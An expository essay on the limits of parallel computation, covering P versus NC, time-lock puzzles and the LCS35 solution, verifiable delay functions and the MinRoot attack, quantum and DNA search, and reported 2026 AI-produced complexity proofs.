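P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time at most some fixed power of log n. Stephen Cook named it "Nick's class" after Nick Pippenger, who had studied circuits of this kind. For an input of a million items, log n is about 20 and its square is 400, so an NC algorithm might need hundreds or thousands of rounds where a sequential one needs millions of steps. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate polynomially many others and still finish in polynomial time.

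NC contains integer addition, multiplication and division, and the main matrix operations, such as computing an inverse or a determinant. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to invert a matrix, clears one column after another, and each column depends on the previous ones. Researchers had to invent a different method to reduce the depth.

No one has found a fast parallel method for some other problems in P. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given a 0 or 1 on each input wire. One processor can do this easily by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed into it. Many processors can evaluate all the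 gates in one layer at the same time, but they still have to go through the layers in sequence, and a circuit with a million gates may have nearly a million layers.

A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would speed up everything in P, because any program that solves a problem in P can be converted into a circuit. Suppose the program runs for t steps on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose memory is a tape. Its run can be recorded as a table in which each row shows the tape's cells at one step, along with where the machine is reading and what state it is in. The contents of each cell depend only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, so a small, fixed group of gates can compute them. Replacing every cell with such a group produces a circuit that outputs the program's answer, with about t² gates and depth proportional to t. Williams's *Parallelizing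 Time With Polynomial Circuits* also uses this standard construction. Because the wiring is the same everywhere, processors can lay out the whole circuit at once without running the program.

For a problem in P, both t and the number of gates are at most a power of n. If the circuit has n⁶ gates, the logarithm of its size is 6 log n. So if a method could evaluate every circuit in time polynomial in the logarithm of its size, it could run every program in P in time polynomial in log n, and P and NC would be the same class.

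Theorists have found dozens of other P-complete problems. One is linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints and which businesses use for planning and scheduling. Another is predicting whether a given cell in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares, will be alive after T steps. Small changes in a problem can greatly affect how much parallel hardware speeds it up. For example, it is P-complete to determine whether the data-compression method LZ78 will add a particular string to its dictionary while compressing a text. For LZ77, an older, related method, the corresponding question is essentially whether the string occurs in the text, which processors can check at every position simultaneously.

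A fast parallel method for any of these problems would give one for all of them. As of October 2026, nobody has found such a method. Most theorists suspect that none exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NC, remains unproved. Like the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, it is supported mainly by a long record of failed attempts to find fast methods. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that some machine-learning tasks need longer sequential computation, also depends on P ≠ NC.

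Even if P ≠ NC, parallel hardware can greatly speed up a P-complete problem. Advancing a Game of Life board with a million cells by 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates, but the updates within each step are independent, so a million processors can finish almost a million times sooner than one. P ≠ NC would mean only that no method using a polynomial number of processors can solve the problem for every input in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. The inputs on which a given method is too slow might be rare. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete, for instance, but a circuit with a million gates in twenty layers takes only about twenty rounds. A problem in NC isn't always practical to solve quickly either, since a method that needs n³ processors would need 10¹⁸ for an input of a million items.

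### What parallel hardware can always save

Parallel hardware can save some time on any long computation. In 1985, Dymond and Tompa proved that a parallel machine can carry out T steps of any Turing machine in a time proportional to T/log T. Its processors try every possible value of certain intermediate results at once, continue from each without waiting for the earlier steps to finish, and check which values were correct. Dymond and Tompa analysed this as a two-player game with pebbles on the graph of the computation, in which a pebble marks a result that one player claims to know. They showed that about T/log T rounds are always enough.

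For a trillion steps, log T is about 40, so a computation that took a year would take about nine days if constant factors did not cancel the speedup. But the number of processors grows exponentially with T/log T. A program of 1,000 steps would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ processors, or about 10³⁰, so the theorem has no direct practical use.

Dymond and Tompa asked how much time a parallel machine could save if the number of processors grew only as a power of T. In a paper whose first version dates from 2005, Williams showed that that many processors can cut the time to T/log T. He divided the computation into about T/log T blocks of about log T steps each. The record of each block is so short that only polynomially many records are possible, so the processors can consider them all at once. They keep a record only if it is consistent with the block before it and with the most recent block that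 wrote to the same place in memory. The checks still run back through the blocks in sequence, so the time remains proportional to the number of blocks.

In Williams's construction, cutting the time by a factor of k requires a number of processors that grows exponentially with k, so each equal increase in k multiplies the hardware again. Williams assumed a machine on which any number of processors can try to write to the same memory location at once. He left open whether the result holds for circuits whose gates each have only a few inputs, as gates in real chips do.

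Much larger savings are certain for some computations that consist only of additions and multiplications. Such a computation, known as an arithmetic circuit, produces a polynomial, and the possible saving depends on the polynomial's degree. If a polynomial of degree d takes C steps in sequence, parallel processors can compute it in a number of steps proportional to

log d × (log C + log d),

and the number of processors is only a power of C × d. The bound appeared in *Fast parallel computation of polynomials using few processors* (1981), a conference paper, and the journal version is by Valiant, Skyum and colleagues (1983). A polynomial of degree 1,000 that takes a billion sequential steps needs about 10 × (30 + 10) = 400 parallel ones, apart from a constant factor.

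The proof rewrites a polynomial of degree d as a sum of products whose factors have about half that degree. It repeats this for each factor, and after about log d rounds only very simple pieces remain. Each round ends with a sum of many terms, which processors can add in parallel using a tree. The theorem assumes that the polynomial has a small circuit, and if Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP is true, some natural polynomials have none.

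The theorem gives no speedup when the degree is enormous. Squaring x repeatedly, t times, takes only t multiplications but produces x to the power 2^t, so the degree d is 2^t and log d is t. The bound is then more than t² parallel steps, which is worse than doing the t squarings in order. Cryptographers chose repeated squaring when they wanted a computation that parallel hardware could not shorten.

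### Puzzles that resist parallel hardware

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner set out to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen time. A bidder might seal an offer until an auction closes, or a diarist might lock away a diary for fifty years. They couldn't rely on a key short enough for one computer to find by trial and error in the intended time, because a thousand computers could divide up the search and finish it in a thousandth of the time. The right key may also come up early by luck. They wanted a task that extra computers couldn't speed up, just as two women can't complete a pregnancy in four and a half months.

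They chose repeated squaring modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. "Modulo n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by n. With the tiny modulus 77 and a starting value of 2, the first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The fourth gives 625, which leaves 9, and the fifth gives 81, which leaves 4.

Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. The factors give φ(77) = (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and by Euler's theorem, 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. Only the exponent's remainder on division by 60 therefore matters. After a million squarings, the exponent is 2 to the power 1,000,000, and about twenty squarings modulo 60 are enough to find that its remainder is 16. The answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶ on division by 77, which is 9. A puzzle's creator uses this shortcut to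 lock a message in moments and then discards the two primes.

A modulus this small allows shortcuts that don't require its factors. The sequence repeats after four steps, and pointer doubling on a table of 77 entries would also work. A real puzzle uses a modulus hundreds of digits long, which makes both methods impractical. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that finding φ(n) is provably as hard as factoring n, and they knew of no other way to avoid the squarings. They wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential, and they allowed for a small amount of parallel work within each squaring.

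*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, over generic rings, the assumption that repeated squaring is sequential is equivalent to the assumption that factoring is hard. A generic method can add and multiply the numbers but can't use how they are written, for instance to check whether one of them is a product of small primes. Faster methods outside that restriction could still exist. A proof that P ≠ NC would not rule them out, because nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete. A proof that P = NC would mean that a fast parallel method exists in theory, although it might need far too many processors to be useful.

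### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, which it promised to open when somebody solved a puzzle set by Ron Rivest. Rivest wanted the puzzle to take about 35 years, and he explained how he chose its length in a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, and assumed that chips would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. Over 35 years, this came to roughly 80 trillion squarings. Because Rivest knew the factors of the modulus, which was about 2,048 bits long, he could get the answer with roughly 2,100 squarings.

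Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the solution on 15 April 2019, about fifteen years early. He used an ordinary desktop processor and a free software library for large numbers. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), and three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months. It ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task.

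Neither Fabrot nor Cryptophage shortened the chain of squarings. Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second over his three and a quarter years, and Cryptophage about 15 million. Rivest's assumptions imply about 66,000 a second for a machine in 2019. That figure is too low partly because Rivest had measured squarings in Java, which is slow for this purpose. A thousand more desktop computers would not have helped Fabrot, but a circuit that completed each squaring about twenty times faster saved Cryptophage more than three years. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for a single squaring had fallen much more than he had predicted.

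In May 2019 Rivest set a successor, CSAIL2019. It requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the original, with a 3,072-bit modulus, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). It also has easier "milestone" versions, the shortest with 2²⁸ squarings. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says the full puzzle is expected to take at least 15 years to solve. At Cryptophage's rate it would take about 150 years, even without allowing for the longer modulus. Solving it by 2034 would therefore require hardware that squares at least ten times faster.

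### Verifiable delay functions

An outsider could check a claimed answer to LCS35 only by repeating the squarings, unless Rivest supplied the factors. The output of a verifiable delay function (VDF) also takes a prescribed time to compute, even on a parallel machine, but it comes with a proof that anybody can check quickly. Under Biryukov and colleagues' definition, an honest user with a moderate number of processors finishes in slightly more than time T, and an attacker with polynomially many processors has only a negligible chance of finishing in less than T.

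*Implementation Study of Cost-Effective Verification for Pietrzak’s VDF in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2024) traces the idea from time-lock puzzles, through a precursor called Sloth, to two efficient schemes based on repeated squaring, one by Wesolowski and one by Pietrzak. In Pietrzak's, the prover claims that T squarings of x give y, and also gives the halfway value, m. This splits the claim into two about chains half as long, one from x to m and the other from m to y. The verifier picks a random number r, which both sides use to merge the two claims into one, that T/2 squarings of x^r × m give m^r × y. If either half was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false. Each round halves the chain, so about 46 rounds would reduce 80 trillion squarings to a claim that the verifier can check directly.

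The main demand for VDFs came from blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, needs random numbers to decide which participants may propose the next blocks. It makes them by mixing contributions from the proposers of 32 successive blocks. The last proposer can see the other contributions, try several values of its own and submit whichever gives the result it prefers. If the mixed value had to go through a VDF first, and the VDF took much longer than the time allowed for a contribution, the last proposer could not learn the result in time to exploit it. This protection fails if an attacker with enough hardware can compute the function much faster than everyone else.

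Repeated squaring would have worked, but someone must first create n and then forget its factors. The Ethereum Foundation planned to have many parties create n jointly so that none of them would know the factors. Auditors from the company ZenGo found an attack on this procedure (Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*). The Foundation then turned to a different function, which Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) proposed in *MinRoot*.

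### How parallel hardware weakened MinRoot

MinRoot works modulo a publicly known prime p of about 254 bits, so the modulus has no secret factors. Its basic step is to take a fifth root, which means finding the number whose fifth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. The usual method raises the given number to a very large power, which takes about 254 squarings in sequence. Checking the result is much faster, because computing a fifth power takes only three multiplications. MinRoot repeats the step about 2⁴⁰ times, with some additions in between. On a chip that the company Supranational designed for it, one step takes 230 billionths of a second, so the whole computation would take nearly three days.

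The designers claimed that even 2¹²⁸ processors could not make the computation more than twice as fast. This could be true only if there was no shortcut through the 2⁴⁰ steps and no parallel method for computing a single root much faster. In 2023, cryptographers at a three-day workshop showed that such a parallel method exists.

The attack works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. For example, modulo 23, the fifth root of 2 is 6 and the fifth root of 3 is 18. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, its fifth root is 6 × 6 × 18 = 648, or 4 modulo 23. Someone with a table of roots for the small primes can therefore find the root of 12 without a long chain of squarings.

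The number 19 is prime and not in the table, but one can find its fifth root by first multiplying it by the fifth power of a known number, say 5. Modulo 23, the fifth power of 5 is 20, and 19 × 20 = 380 leaves 12. The fifth root of 12 is 4, so the fifth root of 19 is 4 divided by 5, which is 10 modulo 23. In the full-sized attack, very many processors each try a different multiplier at once, and one of them is likely to get a number that is a product of small primes. That processor looks up the primes' roots and multiplies them together in a tree.

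Biryukov and colleagues refined the attack in several ways. In one version, they write the disguised number as a fraction whose top and bottom are each about half as long as the number itself. Shorter numbers are much more likely to be products of small primes, so the attack needs fewer processors, though finding the fraction takes time. The table gives some of their results for one root, where a unit of time is roughly one multiplication modulo p.

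| Method | Processors | Table entries in memory | Units of time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chain of squarings | 1 | none | 256 | 1 |
| Fractions | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2⁴⁰ | 68 | 3.7 |
| Parallel test for small factors | 2²⁹ (540 million) | 2⁴⁰ | 13 | 20 |
| Basic attack | 2⁵⁴·⁵ (25 million billion) | none | 6 | 42 |

The attack still performs all 2⁴⁰ steps in sequence, but it computes each one faster. If the whole function gained as much as a single root does, a speed-up of 3.7 would cut three days to about 19 hours, and a speed-up of 20 would cut them to about three and a half hours. These figures ignore the time that messages between the processors take, which could easily exceed the roughly one billionth of a second that each unit represents. Biryukov and colleagues say it is unclear whether anybody could build such a machine. The attack is also very inefficient, since 34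 million processors give less than a fourfold speed-up.

That was still enough to disprove the designers' claim, along with the assumption behind two related functions, VeeDo and Sloth++. Herold and colleagues accept that a larger prime might stop this particular attack. But they concluded that cryptographers did not yet know which attacks to look for, because few had studied how to gain a little speed by wasting vast amounts of hardware. They advised against using VDFs in Ethereum for the time being, although a chip for MinRoot already existed. Computations that people have studied for decades, such as repeated squaring modulo a product of two primes, have a better record than MinRoot, but trust in them also rests on no one having found a faster method.

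### Factoring as a way round the chain

Repeated squaring modulo a product of two primes remains slow only while nobody can factor the modulus, and parallel hardware does help with factoring. Much of the work in the best known methods for ordinary computers is a search that divides well among many machines. Rivest and colleagues relied on primes large enough that factoring takes far more computation than the squarings. A method that has factored some other number therefore threatens CSAIL2019 only if it also works on a 3,072-bit product of two randomly chosen primes. Factoring a much shorter number, or one whose factors have a convenient special form, would not be enough. MinRoot is unaffected because its modulus is prime.

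A large, reliable quantum computer could factor such a modulus with Shor's 1994 algorithm and then skip the chain as the puzzle's author does. Estimates of the resources needed for a related attack have fallen quickly in 2026. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports on a public challenge to design quantum circuits that use fewer resources. In about two months, more than 100 contributors reduced the best circuit's resource score by 86%, to less than half of Google's earlier benchmark.

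That score measures an operation on elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. It does not measure the resources needed to factor a 3,072-bit number, and a more efficient design on paper still needs a machine to run it. Google nevertheless aims to move to cryptography that should withstand quantum computers by 2029, five years before the earliest date MIT expects anyone to finish the CSAIL2019 squarings.

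## Can parallel hardware beat a search that grows exponentially?

A brute-force search tests candidates until one works. Unlike the steps of a time-lock puzzle, these tests don't depend on one another, so any number of processors can divide the list and work without waiting for each other. But each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, and the total work soon exceeds what any hardware we could build can do.

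Suppose a lock has 100 switches and only one setting opens it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A million processors that each test a billion settings a second would take about 40 million years to try them all. The depth D in the bound max(W/p, D) ≤ T is negligible here (one test, plus about a hundred rounds to report the result through a tree), so W/p sets the time. Twice as many processors could finish in 20 million years, or search a lock with 101 switches in the same 40 million. In one year, one such processor can test all the settings of 54 switches, a million can test all the settings of 74, and a trillion can test all the settings of 94.

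Searches like this come up in a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that one processor can check in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to decide whether a round trip through a list of towns can stay within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. Another is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some setting of a group of switches meets every condition on a list. A typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Both problems are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for either would give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists.

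### Computing with DNA

The computer scientist Leonard Adleman tried to get around the shortage of processors with molecules. In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* (1994), he looked for a route through seven cities connected by 14 one-way flights. The route had to start and end at given cities and visit each city once. He gave each city a random code of 20 DNA bases. For each flight, he made a strand that joined the second half of the departure city's code to the first half of the arrival city's. Other strands, complementary to the city codes, held matching flight strands end to end while an enzyme bonded them. The tube held about 30 trillion copies of each flight strand, so random routes of every kind formed at once.

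Adleman then discarded the strands that encoded wrong routes. He copied only strands with the right first and last city, kept those exactly seven cities long, and used magnetic beads to pick out strands that contained the first city, then the second, and so on. Any strand that remained encoded a valid route. A person can solve this puzzle with a pencil, but the laboratory work took about seven days.

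A larger map would have required too much DNA. The time needed would have been manageable, because the number of filtering steps grows only in proportion to the number of cities. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, calculated in *On the Weight of Computations* (1995) that Adleman's method would need more than the Earth's mass in DNA for 200 cities. If two flights leave each city, there are about 2ⁿ routes through n cities. A base weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms, so by a rough calculation, one strand for each route would weigh 1.4 million tonnes for 100 cities and more than the Earth for about 150. Halving the length of the codes would allow only one more city.

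In 2002 Adleman's group used DNA to solve a 3-SAT problem with 20 switches, which has about a million candidate solutions. An ordinary processor that tests a billion candidates a second can check them all in about a millisecond.

### Do quantum computers try every answer at once?

A quantum computer can hold all N candidate answers in a superposition and apply a test to all of them in one operation, which popular accounts often describe as trying every answer at once. But reading the result yields just one candidate. Each candidate has a number called its amplitude, and the probability of reading that candidate is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, the chance of reading the right answer is 1/N, the same as for a blind guess.

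In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to raise the right candidate's amplitude before reading. With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The test changes the right candidate's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The next operation reflects each amplitude about that average, turning x into 1/2 − x. The three wrong candidates go to 0 and the right one goes to 1, so a single test is enough. For a larger N, each step adds at most about 2/√N to the right amplitude, and the search takes about 0.785 × √N steps, or about 785 for a million candidates. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997) that no quantum method can do substantially better if it can only test candidates. This limit does not apply to Shor's factoring algorithm, which uses the arithmetic of the number being factored.

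Grover's algorithm cuts a search from N tests to about √N, but its steps have to run one after another, whereas the tests in a classical search can run at the same time. Extra machines therefore help it less. Christof Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (1999) shows that p quantum computers can do no better than to split the list and search N/p candidates each. Each machine then takes about √(N/p) steps, so p machines shorten the search only by a factor of √p. A million machines finish a thousand times sooner than one, but perform a thousand times as many tests in total.

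The table applies this to the lock with 100 switches, assuming that every machine makes a billion tests a second.

| Machines | Tests in sequence on each | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary processor | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1 million ordinary processors | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 40 million years |
| 1 quantum computer | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10 days |
| 1 million quantum computers | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 15 minutes |

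The last two rows are far too optimistic, because each test takes a long series of quantum operations and error correction slows each operation. At a thousand tests a second, one quantum computer would need 28,000 years and a million would need 28 years. If the lock had 200 switches, the quantum search would again take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Some enormous searches succeed. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. By 2015 researchers had found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,664. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that the numbers up to 7,824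 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, but most of them don't need to be tested separately. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue too, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. A few choices can force a long chain of other colours that ends in a contradiction, which rules out every colouring containing those choices.

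Heule and colleagues used this in two stages. A first program chose which number to split on by trying both colours and measuring how much each choice would simplify the rest of the problem. It divided the problem into about a million cases. A second program then worked through each case separately. Whenever it reached a contradiction, it identified the choices responsible and recorded a rule against that combination, so that it would not try it again.

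The run took about two days on 800 cores of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas, or about 38,000 core-hours. One core would have needed a little over four years. The 800 cores thus offset fewer than ten of the 7,825 doublings, and the reasoning that pruned the search had to offset the rest. According to a report in *Nature* at the time, symmetry and other techniques had cut the number of possibilities to just under a trillion.

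A careless split is a fairer comparison than trying all 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, which nobody would have done. Fixing the colours of 20 arbitrary numbers also produces about a million cases. If those numbers appear in few triples, each case is nearly as hard as the original problem, so the total work grows by almost a factor of a million. Even perfect use of 800 cores would not make up for that. The researchers credited their specially designed look-ahead rules with making the two-day run possible.

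A reader can easily check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 by going through the triples. The proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 has to rule out every possibility, and it filled almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked it by computer and published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which others can rebuild it.

### Does computational hardness limit intelligence?

Many problems that seem hopeless in theory can be solved with this kind of cleverness. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, uses this observation to answer critics who think complexity theory keeps AI from becoming much more powerful than people. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If it grew with the square, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could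 design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could at least copy itself, and that steeply rising difficulty slows progress only if the supply of computing stays fixed.

Branwen reconstructs the critics' case as a chain of premises and thinks every one is doubtful or false. The first is that most of what an intelligent agent has to do is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse. The critics then argue that an agent can solve only small instances of such problems, so the best agent will solve instances only slightly larger than others can. They conclude that the rewards for this advantage are slight, and so are its long-term consequences.

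Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst possible instances of a general problem. An agent can often settle for a nearly optimal answer, or it may face only easy instances. It can also change the task, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that robots needn't recognise their surroundings. Branwen cites a travelling salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible by 2007. A planning program solved a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million switches in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into switches. The program could exploit the structure of the satellite problem, whereas brute force would have failed on a lock with only 100 switches.

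A tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, described in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, shows the value of settling for a "nearly optimal" answer. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003. By June, researchers had established that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a delivery company could have shortened its route by at most 0.008% by waiting. Researchers didn't prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest until May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one processor. They ran it in parallel on many machines, which greatly shortened the wait for the proof.

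Approximation also has limits. In 3-SAT, a random setting of the switches meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because each condition fails in only one of eight cases. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that guaranteeing noticeably more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting meets all the conditions. The lock also stays shut when 99 of its 100 switches are correct. Cipher designers try to make a nearly correct key just as useless to an attacker, although their confidence rests largely on the failure of known attacks. Before the details were clear, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and a group of companies including Google and Microsoft had recently urged a rapid move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, following new advances in cryptography.

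Branwen makes a weaker point about hardware, proposing that a powerful agent could overcome the scaling by acquiring thousands or millions of times more computing power. When the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a million times more computing power allows instances a thousand times larger, but for the lock it allows only 20 more switches.

The essay's argument that small advantages matter is more convincing. It compares Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games, but 99.8% of five-game matches. No complexity theorem rules out such a lead, since the program does not have to play perfect chess. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". This answers the critics, but there may still be problems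 that no amount of hardware can solve exactly.

### A faster method for 3-SAT

A better algorithm can speed up a search far more than a better computer can. Hansen, Kaplan and colleagues proved in *Faster k-SAT Algorithms Using Biased-PPSZ* (2019) that a randomised method solves 3-SAT with n switches in roughly 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 420 billion steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. If we ignore the smaller factors that this estimate leaves out, one processor doing a billion steps a second would finish in seven minutes, while brute force would take a million such processors 40 million years.

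Even so, 1.307ⁿ is exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers used it to show that many other problems must be hard if it was true. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that it is false. OpenAI says its model made the discovery on 16 October and the proof-verifying program Lean checked it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

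Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, whose work on parallel simulation gave the T/log T result, are helping to organise an independent review. They have said that taking part does not mean they certify the proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then two other researchers had posted simpler versions of the proof, and in late November a preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another argument against the hypothesis.

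The new algorithm's running time is mainly 2 raised to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor after n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c works for every n. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would be 0.97 for a million switches and would reach one half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many extra switches. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

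This supports one of Branwen's less practical points, that a conjecture about hardness may turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't yet make any real search shorter.

### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

Four weeks later the same two companies announced the opposite kind of result, that certain calculations have no efficient method. Their example involves two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of many products, and only the signs differ. A 13-by-13 matrix has more than six billion products, as NDTV notes. Gaussian elimination gives the determinant of a 100-by-100 matrix with about 333,000 multiplications. For the permanent of a matrix of that size, the standard shortcut, which Herbert Ryser published in 1963, still has to add up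 results for 2¹⁰⁰ sets of columns.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that arithmetic circuits, which only add and multiply, cannot compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The class VP consists of the polynomials (of moderate degree) that such circuits can compute within that limit. VNP also contains polynomials that add up exponentially many easily computed terms, and the permanent is among the hardest of these. The conjecture is therefore written VP ≠ VNP.

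Anthropic published a proof of about 70 pages on 23 November 2026 and named its Claude model as the sole author. OpenAI published a partly different proof about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic's paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of a matrix eventually exceeds every fixed power of the matrix's size. It makes a similar claim for a polynomial that adds up all the round trips through a set of cities, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*.

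Both companies also released formal proofs in Lean. Anthropic's is about 73,000 lines long, and three independently written checkers have accepted it, according to Root.cz. This is strong evidence that the formal statements follow from their assumptions. But those statements may not match everything in the paper, and a check of the separation may not cover every numerical bound in the papers. Anthropic stated in its documentation at publication that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Root.cz found no public record of a complete independent review.

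If the proofs hold, they set a minimum for the total work W but don't rule out a small serial depth D. Ryser's formula combines a small depth with exponential work. For a 100-by-100 matrix, processors could add the entries in each row for every set of columns in about 7 rounds, multiply the 100 row sums in another 7, and combine the 2¹⁰⁰ results through a tree in 100 more. The total depth is only about 114, but running that fast requires more than 10³⁰ processors. Because T is at least W/p, a polynomial number of processors would take longer than polynomial time, however well they divided the work.

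Depth is never the main obstacle for polynomials in VP, because the 1983 theorem of Valiant, Skyum and colleagues turns any small circuit of moderate degree into a shallow one. The separation leaves both P versus NC and P versus NP open, and it covers only methods that add and multiply. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda (2004) showed that a program that can also make random choices and compare numbers can estimate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within 1%, or any other chosen margin, in polynomial time.

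## How many dependent steps can a language model carry out?

Ryser's formula for the permanent needs very little depth, but the amount of work is impossible for large matrices. A language model that answers without writing anything first is limited by depth instead. It does billions of operations for each token, but nearly all of them run in parallel, and the longest chain of dependent steps is short.

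Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise these lists in layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds a weighted mixture of the earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. A list in layer 10 depends on the lists in layer 9 but not on any other list in layer 10. Processors can therefore handle all the tokens in a layer at the same time, but they must compute the layers in order.

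This makes training fast, because the whole text is available from the start and the model can be trained to predict every token in a single pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers that trains on a passage of 32,768 tokens. One pass over the passage takes 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a passage of the same length takes 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 steps, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Recurrent neural networks pass a running summary from each token to the next, so even reading a text takes a chain of steps as long as the text. Transformers, which replaced them, were designed without that chain so that training could run in parallel.

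### Constant-depth circuits

Theorists use a class of problems called TC⁰ to describe what a single pass can do. A problem is in TC⁰ if there is a circuit that solves it for each input length, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, and the depth stays the same however long the input becomes. The circuits consist of NOT gates and of AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, TC² with the square of that logarithm, and so on. All these classes together make up NC.

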